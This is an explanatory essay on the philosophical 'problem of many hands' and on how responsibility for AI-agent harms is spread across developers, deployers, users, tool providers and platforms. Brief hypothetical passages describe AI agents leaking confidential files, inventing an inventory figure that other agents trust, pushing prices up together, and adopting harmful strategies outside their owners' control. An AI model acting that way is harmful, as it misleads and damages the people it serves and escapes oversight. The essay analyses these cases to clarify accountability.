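# The problem of many hands when AI systems interact

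## Where the problem of many hands comes from

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any individual responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named it in 1980 in an article about government officials, and writers on engineering and computing ethics later took it up. The same difficulty arises in assigning responsibility for the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs belonging to many separate firms helped drive US share prices steeply down and most of the way back up within about half an hour.

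In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson began with how a modern state ordinarily makes policy. For example, one official drafts a measure, another estimates its cost, a committee amends it, a minister signs it and a local office decides how to apply it. If the measure turns out badly, each of them has contributed something and none has made the policy alone. Thompson wrote that it is therefore difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Even if an inquiry found out exactly who did what, it might still have no rule for turning those facts into a judgement about responsibility.

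Thompson was also responding to political philosophers who, in the 1970s, wrote a good deal about "dirty hands", the question whether public life may require a leader to do things that would be wrong in private life. They tended to picture one person gathering the facts and making the choice alone. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, a later version of the article, objected that this picture obscures how government works, because officials rarely decide anything alone. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observed that when many people share in a decision, those who bear some of the responsibility are less likely to see that they do, and other people are less likely to hold them responsible.

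### The two usual answers

The hierarchical answer is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of command, which has the advantage of quickly identifying someone. The best-known source of this approach is Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy. Parliamentary systems use a form of it when a minister answers to parliament for everything a department does.

Thompson objects that blaming the person at the top may single out the wrong person. In real governments, subordinates bargain, delay and act on their own initiative, and influence often travels along informal lines rather than down the hierarchy. A leader may therefore take the blame for something that no leader could have prevented. Thompson also describes a familiar ritual in which a politician announces that he or she "takes responsibility" for a failure and typically suffers few consequences. The announcement often cuts short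 the search for the people whose choices mattered.

The collective answer blames everyone in the organisation, or the organisation itself. This avoids unfairly singling out an individual, and an organisation can pay compensation and reform itself in ways that a single clerk cannot. But Thompson argues that if only the organisation is responsible, then its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever each one did. An official who fought a bad policy from the inside is then judged the same as the official who pushed it through.

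The collective answer also leaves open the question of which individuals should do what. When a court fines an agency, particular people bear the cost and particular officials have to carry out the reforms. Officials have reasons to like this answer, since blaming the organisation or "the system" is, as Thompson noted in *Restoring Responsibility*, one of the most common ways of avoiding responsibility. He does not object to suing or fining organisations, but he rejects holding *only* organisations responsible.

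Both answers distort responsibility, in Thompson's word, because they ignore what a person did and knew at the time. One assigns responsibility by rank and the other by group membership.

### Personal responsibility and its two criteria

Thompson's own answer, personal responsibility, puts those facts back. He would judge each official as an individual, using conditions that most moral theories already share. An official is morally responsible for an outcome only if the official meets both of them:

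- **The causal criterion.** Something the official did, or failed to do, helped to bring the outcome about.
- **The volitional criterion.** The official did not act in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. In plain words, the official knew or should have known what was going on, and could have done otherwise.

The causal criterion is easy to meet. In the 1987 book in which he developed the argument, Thompson called his version "deliberately weak". A person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for what that person did or failed to do. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of the book, Dobel (1988) points out that this makes far more people responsible and removes most of the usual excuses. But passing the test shows only that someone was one cause among many, not how much blame the person deserves.

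Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains that causation sets a threshold for responsibility, while the volitional criterion concerns knowledge and freedom of action, which come in degrees and so allow degrees of responsibility. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials are seldom literally forced to act. Compulsion in office usually means having to choose among bad options, and the official still answers for that choice. On this approach, one official can be more responsible than another without owing a larger share of the compensation, which is a separate legal matter.

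New York City's fiscal crisis of 1975 illustrates the two criteria. For years the city had covered its deficits by borrowing, and by the end of March 1975 it owed about $14 billion. That November the state legislature suspended enforcement of the city's short-term debts because the city could not pay them. On the hierarchical view, Mayor Abe Beame was responsible for the crisis because he was in charge when it broke. Thompson, as Dobel reports, thought that Beame should not really be blamed for the measures he had to take as mayor to control a crisis he had inherited. He had little room to do otherwise. But Beame had earlier served as the city's controller, budget director and assistant budget director, and the accounting practices and policies of those years had helped to cause the crisis. Thompson held that Beame should carry a great share of the blame for those practices and policies.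 On this account, a person remains responsible for what he did in earlier offices.

Many people besides Beame contributed. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the sale of stocks and bonds, spent 19 months on the case and described their findings in SEC (1977). In the six months before the end of March 1975, the city sold about $4 billion of short-term notes, a substantial part of them to thousands of small investors. It had cut the minimum purchase from $100,000 to $10,000 to reach them. City officials kept the books in a way that made the budget look balanced. The banks that underwrote the notes knew of the city's troubles and disclosed too little. The staff concluded that lawyers advising on the sales and the agencies that rated the debt also failed in their duties "in varying degrees".

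Nearly all of these parties meet the causal criterion, because the notes could not have reached the market without them. They differ in what they knew. On 1 October 1974, at the start of the period, a consultant to the city's comptroller had written in an internal memorandum that the city was carrying forward "bogus receivables", money it claimed others owed it, and that the bad items might exceed $500 million. After that, the comptroller's office could not easily plead ignorance. The SEC staff found that the mayor and the comptroller had misled investors with reassuring statements, though their report did not determine anyone's legal liability. That finding also qualifies Thompson's leniency towards Beame as mayor, because an inherited deficit may excuse harsh budget measures but not misleading the people who were buying the city's notes.

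Thompson never claimed that this method accounts for everything. In his later essays he conceded that even after an inquiry has blamed every individual as far as it fairly can, the harm may be larger than all their faults put together. He proposed that organisations name overseers in advance to find and correct structural defects.

### Bovens and complex organisations

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, extended the analysis to complex organisations in his 1998 book *The Quest for Responsibility*. In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he considers the problem from the position of a court, parliament or auditor that wants an explanation and has to decide whom to summon. He defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, another may question and judge it, and consequences may follow.

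Time makes the problem of many hands worse. Many people work on a policy over months or years. New committee members adopt practices whose origin nobody remembers, add ideas of their own, and often leave before anyone can see that the ideas have failed. By the time anyone looks for the people responsible, some of them have gone. Bovens calls the resulting conduct of an organisation "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

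Bovens counts four strategies where Thompson had three, because he splits the collective answer in two. *Corporate* accountability treats the organisation as a single legal person that can be sued or fined. *Collective* accountability lets an outsider hold any member to account for the whole organisation. The other two strategies are *hierarchical* and *individual*. Bovens tests the collective version on a fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, where officials had kept secret accounts. He writes that it makes a substantial difference whether someone was the director who ordered the accounts opened, the head of finance who condoned the deposits, or a statistician who was only processing data. He thinks collective blame suits small bodies that actually decide together, such as some cabinets.

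Bovens agrees with Thompson that judging each person by their actual contribution is morally far more adequate than the alternatives, and medical disciplinary tribunals already judge doctors this way. He also explains that courts and regulators often pursue the organisation instead because this spares them from establishing which official met which conditions. Judging individuals is the fairest strategy, but it requires the most information, which outsiders to a large organisation usually lack.

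### The parties to an AI system

AI products today also pass through many hands, most of them in separate companies. This is especially true of AI agents, which take actions such as sending messages or placing orders with little step-by-step direction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, sets out what the developer, deployer and user of such a system each know. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, adds tool providers to this list in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). When agents belonging to different owners meet, the platform they meet on is also involved.

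| Party | What it contributes | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Builds and trains the model | The model's limits and known ways of failing | How others will use the model |
| Deployer | Adapts the model to a purpose and sets what it may do | Its own settings and the intended use | Weaknesses that the developer has not disclosed |
| User | Sets the goal and starts the task | What the task is for and what is at stake | Weaknesses found further back in the chain |
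| Tool provider | Supplies a service the agent calls on, such as email, search or payments | The requests that reach its service | The goal behind a request |
| Platform | Runs the place where agents meet, and its rules | What the agents do there | The instructions each owner gave |

One company may fill several rows, and several companies may share one, since a model can pass through several deployers before anyone uses it. The labels also vary. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and uses "deployer" for what Reed and colleagues call the user. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find a many-hands problem in how firms build and deploy agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, they argue that the Act relies on clearly defined roles, and that agents widen the gaps in what those who hold these roles know.

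*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an AI agent that can handle files and messages for its user, imagines a user who asks it to "organize project materials and send an update". The agent gathers documents, writes a summary, chooses recipients and sends confidential material to the wrong group. The user's instruction was vague, the agent planned badly, a plugin (an add-on tool) may have fetched too much, and the configuration allowed the message to go out. Changing any one of these might have prevented the leak, so the but-for test identifies all of them as causes. Whether the agent itself can be a hand is disputed, but there are people behind each of the other causes. As in New York, responsibility has to be sorted out by what each of them knew and could have done.

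*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns responsibility according to an agent's structure. It divides the agent into a language model, a set of independent tools and a "wrapper", the program that coordinates them. The wrapper should reject false results from a tool and has the ultimate responsibility for shielding the user from harm, while the user has the final responsibility for having used the chain at all. If software cannot bear responsibility, the wrapper's share presumably falls to whoever built or runs it. This is a usable default, but it is close to the hierarchical answer, which holds the minister responsible, and is open to Thompson's objection that the party in charge may have been unable to prevent the failure.

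It is harder to say how much the party in charge can know. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm using an AI system may be unaware of a risk inside it. Another company in the chain may know of the risk and not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. That company may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only once the system is in use. Thompson's criteria work well for a company that knew of a risk and kept quiet, which is close to what happened in New York. They work much less well when the risk came from combining technologies that nobody had seen run together. Everyone's ignorance might then be excusable under the volitional criterion.

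IMDA gives a hypothetical case from supply management in which one agent invents an inventory figure and passes it on. The agents downstream treat the figure as fact and order far too much or far too little stock. IMDA holds that the organisation deploying the agents remains accountable. It also advises that organisation to check whether an outside supplier's product records which tools the agent called and what it accessed, so deployers evidently cannot assume they will have even these records.

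The chain of people involved is longest on platforms where agents interact. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people tend to treat an agent's owner as responsible, although agents do not reliably behave as if they answer to that owner. It also reports that responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers once agents start to trigger one another's behaviour. Moltbook, a site built for agents to talk to each other, had 1.5 million of them by February 2026, according to the BBC. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) consider an agent that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on such a site, each with its own developer and user. They warn that it may be impossible to trace the agent's conduct to any one person's choices.

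## How engineering and computing ethics define the problem

Writers on engineering ethics kept Thompson's phrase but changed its meaning. For Thompson, the problem of many hands is that some contributors may well be responsible, but it is hard to tell which ones and to what extent. In a 2015 book, the philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define it as a gap between collective and individual responsibility. According to their definition, quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem arises when "the collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome" and none of the individuals can. In that case, even a thorough inquiry will not find a responsible individual.

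New York's fiscal crisis was a problem of many hands in Thompson's sense, but it left no responsibility gap, because several contributors knew enough at the time to deserve blame.

An applied ethics course at Delft University of Technology uses an invented case with the opposite pattern. One person studies the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material. The director of a fire brigade hires a designer, who makes uniforms out of it, and a fourth person cleans them. The material then turns out to cause cancer after contact with washing powder. Everyone knows who did what. But if none of the four had any reason to suspect the combination, each can plead excusable ignorance, and it still seems that between them they should have found out before anyone wore the uniforms.

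Thompson comes close to this idea when he concedes that an inquiry may blame several people and still leave some of the harm unattributed, but a gap in van de Poel's sense leaves nobody to blame. Some philosophers doubt that such cases are common. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that others have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short.

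The definition also requires that the collective be responsible, which needs its own argument. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, a philosophy article, argues that a group is not responsible merely because none of its members is. A group can reduce its members' responsibility without becoming responsible itself, for instance by creating a lawless atmosphere in which it is harder to behave well, so the total amount of responsibility is not fixed. In the case of the uniforms, then, four good excuses do not show that the group is responsible. One would also have to show that the four could reasonably have done something together, such as arranging a test.

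### Five senses of responsibility

Van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish five senses of responsibility. Obligation and virtue concern what someone should do in future, while accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern what has already happened. Each sense has its own version of the problem of many hands, so one event can leave a gap in responsibility in some senses but not in others.

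| Sense | What it means | The firefighters' uniforms |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The person ought to see to it that something happens | A gap, if nobody had the task of testing the material with washing powder |
| Virtue | The person willingly takes on obligations and uses judgement in doing so | A gap, if all four kept to their own jobs and nobody thought to ask |
| Accountability | The person should explain what he or she did | No gap, since each of the four can explain his or her part |
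| Blameworthiness | The person deserves blame | A gap, if each one's ignorance was excusable |
| Liability | The person should pay or put things right | No gap, if the law makes the brigade or the manufacturer pay without proof of fault |

Whether a gap matters depends on why one is assigning responsibility. A gap in blame does little harm if the aim is to pay for the firefighters' treatment and somebody pays. If the aim is to stop the next material from making people ill, the most important gap is that nobody is obliged to prevent it, and paying for treatment does not fill that gap. Filling one gap can also prevent another. Once the brigade has given someone the job of testing new materials, that person can no longer easily plead ignorance, so a later failure need not leave a gap in blame.

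The article *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* describes two varieties of the problem. In the backward-looking variety, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. In the forward-looking variety, people need to act together to achieve something, but it is unclear who should do what. Examples of the second include poverty, global warming and, on a small scale, poor communication inside an organisation.

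The reviewer's main objection concerns how anyone comes to have an obligation. One account in the book relies on consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Consequentialism may imply that somebody should test the material without implying who, and van de Poel and his co-authors suggest that a consequentialist could choose whoever is best placed to do it. The reviewer replies that a consequentialist would not accept this as a general rule, because the best-placed person may have something more valuable to do. The laboratory scientist might be the best person to test uniforms but do more good by continuing her research.

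The book also proposes that the people involved help develop the procedures for dividing responsibility, in the hope that they will agree on a fair distribution despite their different moral views. The reviewer doubts that they will. If they disagree about what fairness is, they may not agree on anything that settles a particular case. Companies that expect to pay for the outcome have another reason to disagree.

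### Collectives without a shared aim

The gap definition needs a collective that can bear responsibility, so the book distinguishes three kinds. The first is an organised group, such as a company or a ministry. The second is a group of people acting jointly, such as people dragging a car into a lake together. Both have a collective aim, which individuals hold in their minds but can achieve only together. The third is an occasional collection, whose members have no collective aim, but whom we can reasonably expect to organise or act jointly to avoid harm or do good.

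*Being implicated*, an article on guilt and indignation, gives a simple example. An earthquake brings down a man's house, and a beam pins him to the floor. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear his cries and walk on because the site is dirty and the weather is bad. Each deserves indignation for ignoring the cries. Yet moving the beam would have taken two of them, so no single passer-by's indifference explains the man's death. The three share no aim, but it is reasonable to expect that they would have gone to look, found each other and lifted the beam.

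Not everyone accepts that a collection like this can itself be responsible. Calling a set of people collectively responsible may mean only that each of them bears some responsibility, or it may mean that the collective is a responsible agent. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* finds the second claim far more controversial. The reviewer of the 2015 book has a related complaint. The book says that the content of a collective aim may be "irreducibly collective" but does not explain whether this means something trivial or something quite strong.

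Climate change is one of the two main examples in that part of the book. No single person's emissions cause the damage and no single person could avert it, so it is hard to blame any one emitter for the damage as a whole. Emitters also share no aim, though one can reasonably expect them to organise. On these definitions, there is plausibly a gap in blameworthiness, but there need not be one in obligation, because each person can still cut emissions or press for an agreement.

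*Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms* disputes even the existence of a gap in blame. It argues that anyone who emits greenhouse gases knowingly and avoidably joins a group that is morally responsible for the harm, and should take all possible steps to leave that group, for example by emitting less. Someone with no alternative to driving to work would presumably not be a member. Thompson's volitional criterion thus returns as a test of group membership.

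Separate firms running AI systems, like emitters, have no shared aim. Suppose several online shops use AI agents to set prices, and the agents react to one another until customers are paying far too much. Each shop is pursuing only its own sales. The shops count as an occasional collection only if we can reasonably expect them to organise, which depends on what they can know and do. All three passers-by heard the man's cries, and any of them who had gone closer would have seen what to do, but a shop that sees only its own agent's records may have no such warning. The shops also need some means of acting together, such as a trade association or a common platform, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree on.

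Firms in one industry that have already been through such a failure could meet these conditions. Most owners of the agents on Moltbook could not, since they do not know each other and have no body through which to agree. The company running the site could change its rules without them, but the responsibility would then belong to the company and not to a collection. The book's case study of an occasional collection is closer to an industry than to Moltbook's owners. It follows the farmers, agricultural organisations, Dutch agriculture ministry and European Community involved with a manure-processing facility in the Netherlands. These parties had their own interests and already had ways of dealing with one another.

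The gap definition therefore excludes the kind of harm that worries people most about interacting AI systems. When unconnected firms cause a harm that none of them could have anticipated, and they had no way to organise, neither the individual firms nor the collective is responsible, so the definition counts the harm as bad luck and not as a problem of many hands. A defender could answer that firms should expect trouble of this general kind. Thompson applies that standard to executives, who can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, so long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

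### Nissenbaum's four barriers and the Therac-25

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied Thompson's idea to computing in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, sets out her earlier reasoning. She took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by a faulty action. They are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. She feared that in a society dependent on computers, there would be more and more harms for which nobody stepped forward.

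One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists contributing factors including software errors, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software's design and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nissenbaum's list, quoted in Davis's *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010), includes at least two significant coding errors, a faulty microswitch and the absence of hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop a machine when it is in an unsafe state. The manufacturer, AECL, had exaggerated the system's reliability in its safety analysis, and in at least two cases the hospitals had been negligent.

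When many people help build a system, it can be hard to tell who caused a harm. Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels in computing. First, nobody in a software company makes every decision about a product. Second, separate teams write its parts, often relying on code from elsewhere. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the program runs on hardware, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed. In the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, both the code and a switch were defective.

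Nissenbaum also pointed out that the most visible cause of an accident is often far from the people who made the important decisions. One Therac-25 operator testified that she was used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient. She was the last person who could have intervened, but other people had designed the messages and left out the interlocks.

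**Bugs** make it hard to tell whether anyone was at fault. Nissenbaum used the word for errors in modelling and design as well as coding. Programmers often describe bugs as inevitable, like natural hazards, for which nobody is to blame. This excuses little of what happened with the Therac-25, because even if some coding errors were unavoidable, AECL tested the machine inadequately and sold it without interlocks.

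The excuse also weakens with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it because it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, so one could ask whether he had been negligent, but few people would accept the same excuse today.

Using **the computer as a scapegoat** hides the people who should be held responsible. When a computer takes over a task from a person in a responsible position, people naturally blame the computer for mistakes in that task and don't look for anyone else responsible. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but has no intentions.

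**Ownership without liability** lets a company avoid answering for harm even when the cause and the fault are clear. Software firms were strengthening their property rights in programs while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the programs did. This barrier is easier to see in packaged software, whose licence the buyer accepts by opening the box, than in the Therac-25.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, whose 1993 study of the Therac-25 accidents is the standard account, concluded that it is hard to blame a single person. Any one party's actions might not have been fatal without the others'. That makes the case a problem of many hands by Thompson's definition, but not clearly by van de Poel's, since several parties were negligent and could have acted differently.

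Responsibility can be easier to assign when the outcome is described more narrowly. It is hard to hold any one person responsible for three deaths, but easier to hold someone responsible for approving a safety analysis that exaggerated the machine's reliability. Thompson recommends narrowing the description. He notes that one may find no individual who caused the environmental harm of the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but have more success finding who was responsible for the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

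### Davis's objection

Michael Davis, a philosopher who specialises in engineering ethics, thinks that Nissenbaum confused many hands with many causes. He sees many hands as a problem for outsiders. If a board decides by majority vote, the public may not know who voted for the decision, but each member does. In his view, a fuller record would solve the problem, and it hardly arises for people asking about their own responsibility. Here he understates Thompson's claim that the difficulty might remain even with a complete record.

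Davis treats the Therac-25 as a case of many causes. Engineers design systems with redundancy, so a disaster usually takes several independent failures, none of which is the sole cause. Davis denies that this makes anyone less responsible. Blame and the duty to explain one's part may not shrink as more people are involved, the way each person's share of a bill does.

Which cause to single out depends on why one is asking. Davis borrows Feinberg's distinction between looking for a cause to explain an event, to assign blame or to fix something. A failure generally has three candidate causes: operator error, a failing in the organisation and a flaw in the design. Someone assigning blame may settle on the operator who ignored the messages. An engineer has reason to look at the messages, the training and the interlocks, because somebody can change those.

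Davis also challenges the gap definition's conditions, because he does not think responsibility strictly requires choice and knowledge. Suppose a careful driver hits a cat that runs out from between parked cars. The driver is not at fault, but ought to stop, see whether anything can be done for the cat and perhaps call the police. Davis considers this a real but limited responsibility that comes simply from having caused the death. In the same way, AECL could investigate the accidents and publish its findings before anyone knew who was at fault, as long as it accepted that its machine seemed to be involved.

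People can therefore *take* responsibility, and Davis thinks that engineers have done so as a profession. Their codes of ethics require them to acknowledge errors, and they expect one another to study disasters and report what they find. Repeating a known mistake is then a kind of incompetence. Davis's view is a strong reply to the claim that complex technology makes accountability impossible, and it has much in common with the 2015 book's idea of responsibility as virtue.

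Davis's argument does not show that anyone will step forward, which was Nissenbaum's worry. Davis notes that many managers and politicians respond to a disaster by calling in "spin doctors". When several companies have contributed to a harm, each can wait for another to start the investigation, and a professional code binds only members of the profession. Davis's example of a person taking responsibility is President Truman's "The buck stops here", which is close to the ritual that Thompson distrusted. Davis's engineers differ from Thompson's politicians in that they take on a task, the investigation, as well as the blame.

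### What machine learning changed

Cooper and colleagues returned to the four barriers because machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data instead of rules written by programmers, had altered each of them. It worsened the problem of many hands by involving more people. One group decides what the system should predict and collects the data, another chooses a type of model, and others train many versions and pick the one that scores best on some measure. Still others monitor the model in use. Developers may repeat the early stages many times before release. A bias can enter with the choice of data and grow when developers select a model, so the fault lies at no single stage.

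Developers also usually adapt a model that a large company has already trained, such as Google's language model BERT. Many people built that model too, so the problem repeats inside each component. The model's makers designed it for general use, but the harm occurs in a particular use, and they may share the blame if they never said clearly what it was suitable for. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet. Their optimism is more plausible for components that somebody deliberately assembled into a product than for separate products that interact only after release, where nobody has a record of the whole.

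Calling an error a bug was sometimes an evasion in 1996. The excuse is more plausible now, because a system that learns statistically will make some mistakes even when everyone has built it well. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94 per cent of the time, as its developers promised. When it misses a patient's tumour, the patient is harmed, but the developers can reply that the system is performing as expected. If the patient's family rejects this, the developers can call the error a bug. If the family rejects that too, the developers can go back to the expected error rate. Developers can therefore use a promised level of accuracy as a scapegoat, although people chose that level and decided it was good enough.

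Developers can also use randomness as an excuse. Training a tumour-detection model on the same examples in a different order can change its performance by a surprising amount. When a patient is harmed, the developer may blame chance, although nobody had to release that version of the model.

Ownership without liability has also taken new forms. Vendors refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems, citing trade secrets. Makers of robots and vehicles may blame the person using the machine, which Cooper and colleagues call treating "the human user as scapegoat". They say this happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system.

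Their article combines Nissenbaum's approach with Bovens's view of accountability as a relationship, which raises the question of who is owed an explanation. Suppose a system makes more errors for one population than for others, and one member of that population is harmed as a result. The developers may owe an explanation to that person alone, or to everyone they exposed to the higher risk. The answer may depend on whether the risk arose in the training data or in a later choice about how to use the system, which is hard to establish when many hands are involved.

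Cooper and colleagues do not think the barriers are permanent. Many researchers treated unfairness as something to correct, rather than dismissing discriminatory results as a bug or an unavoidable property of learning from biased data, and developed training methods that are less sensitive to such data. To address the problem of many hands, Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing each stage of development, not only the finished system, and agreeing on standards of care for reusing other people's models. They add that all the contributors could, in principle, be accountable.

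It also supports strict liability, the legal rule that makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault, for those best placed to prevent the harm. They, rather than the victims, would then pay for bad luck, which would give them a reason to take great care. In van de Poel's terms, this closes a gap in liability but not any gap in blame. It is still difficult to say who is best placed. For the skin-cancer system, it may be the developer or the hospital. For pricing agents that different shops have bought from different suppliers, there may be no such party until somebody gains the power to see and stop them all.

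## The view that individuals can still be held responsible

Thompson thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early. When many parties contribute to a harm, each usually has an excuse. Anyone who accepts all the excuses will find a responsibility gap, but Thompson accepts few of them. Braham and van Hees, two philosophers who use game theory, go further and state exact conditions for individual responsibility. Their conditions also apply to people who have no common employer and have never met.

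### Three excuses

"Someone else would have done it" is more often true in an organisation than in private life, because one official can easily replace another. Suppose a clerk signs an order evicting a family that has paid its rent, and says that a colleague would otherwise have signed it. If that is true, the clerk's signature fails the but-for test, since the eviction would have happened anyway. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one official, it works for all of them. The colleague could have pointed to the next person in the office, and so on, and nobody would be responsible for the order.

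He therefore amends the but-for test, following the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. The clerk's signature passes this test because, without the willing colleague, the family would have lost its home only if the clerk signed.

On Thompson's standard, ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. An oil company's executive may not know that a particular drilling team will skip a procedure on a given day, but if the company gives crews strong incentives to finish quickly, a competent executive should expect them to compromise on safety. How much care can be demanded depends partly on the stakes and on whether blame would deter anyone. The same reasoning covers a firm that lets an AI agent place orders unattended. The firm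 cannot predict which orders will go wrong, but it can know that some will. The standard is harder to apply, though, when systems react to one another faster than people can follow.

As for compulsion, Thompson compares officials who say "I had no choice" to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Anyone assigning blame has to specify which alternatives were realistically available. US regulators, for example, may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety given the greater risk, so they can be held responsible for the terms of the drilling even if not for allowing it.

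Rejecting the excuses still leaves many people who contributed to the outcome to some degree. Thompson, following Feinberg, argues that which of them people single out depends on what they expect of someone in that position. An executive may have contributed less to a blowout than the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, people may legitimately cite that failure as one of the most important causes.

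These replies work best inside an organisation, where an executive has subordinates, a job description and a record of earlier failures to learn from. Firms whose AI agents happen to use the same website share none of these, so judging their responsibility requires conditions that do not depend on rank or role.

### Three conditions

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for an outcome, or for some feature of it, on three conditions:

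- **Agency.** The person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong. A sleepwalker who makes a mess is not responsible for it.
- **Causal relevance.** What the person did was a cause of the outcome, by the NESS test.
- **Avoidance.** The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make him or her a cause. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death had no such alternative.

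In an example from Braham and van Hees, three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people are enough to lift it, but all three do. By the but-for test, none of the walkers caused the rescue, because if any one of them had not helped, the other two could have lifted the trunk. By the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, a person's action is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome and would not have been enough without that action. The actions of any two walkers form such a set, so all three walkers caused the rescue.

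The avoidance condition concerns a person's chance of being a cause of the outcome, not the chance that the outcome occurs. Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who fire at the same victim at the same moment. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, because the second was going to shoot anyway. But the first could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding his fire, so he is responsible, and so is the second. This answers the excuse "someone else would have done it" more directly than Thompson does. Thompson rejects the excuse because nobody would be responsible if everyone could use it. Under the avoidance condition, the excuse fails even for a single person, because what someone else would have done does not affect whether that person could have avoided being a cause.

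Blame depends partly on whether a person had a reasonable alternative. A driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker helps to cause the bank robbery in which the carjacker uses it, but nobody could reasonably ask him to refuse. Driving a large car for pleasure on a Sunday may produce the same emissions as driving it to hospital with a wife in labour, but only the pleasure driver had a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave open what makes an alternative reasonable and assume that some moral theory will settle it. Two people can therefore accept all three conditions and still disagree about who is to blame.

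The NESS test also goes wrong when one applies it to plans instead of acts. Suppose one assassin poisons a victim in the morning, and a second plans to shoot the victim that afternoon unless there are signs of poison. The second assassin's plan was enough to guarantee the death, so the test counts it as a cause, although he never fired. Braham and van Hees say that one should apply the test to what people actually did, in the order they did it. The same caution applies to software, which often contains instructions for situations that never arise.

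They apply these conditions to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each keep too many animals and ruin it. No single herder could have saved the pasture by keeping fewer animals. But every herder is responsible if each could reasonably have kept fewer, and if each herd belonged to some group of herds just large enough to ruin the land. A herder whose family would have starved with fewer animals is excused, because keeping fewer was not a reasonable alternative.

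### Four firms and one service

Suppose four firms each run an AI agent that sends 400 requests a minute to the same online service, which fails above 1,000. One morning all four agents run at once. The service receives 1,600 requests a minute and goes down.

No firm passes the but-for test. If any one firm had sent nothing, the other three would still have sent 1,200 requests, enough to bring the service down. Thompson's amended test does not quite fit either, because it sets aside other acts that were sufficient to produce the outcome, and no single firm's requests were sufficient. Under the NESS test, each firm is a cause because it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any three firms send enough requests to bring the service down, but two send only 800, which is not enough.

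The avoidance condition depends on what each firm could expect of the others. Suppose each firm knows there are three others, each of which independently runs its agent half the time.

| Rivals running | Chance | Requests if the firm stays out | Requests if the firm runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 400 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 400 | 800 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 800 | 1,200 (fails) |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1,200 (fails) | 1,600 (fails) |

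If the firm stays out, the service fails only if all three rivals run, which has a 1/8 chance. If the firm runs, the service fails if at least two rivals run, so the chance of failure rises to 3/8 + 1/8, or 1/2. The chance that the firm will be a cause of a failure rises from 0 to 1/2, because a firm that sends nothing is never a cause. Only the second comparison matters for the avoidance condition. If it was reasonable to ask the firms to wait, all four are responsible for the outage.

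The two comparisons give different results when a firm is certain that its three rivals will run. The service will then fail whatever the firm does, so running does not change the chance of failure. But running raises the firm's chance of being a cause of the failure from 0 to 1, and the firm is in the position of the first sniper.

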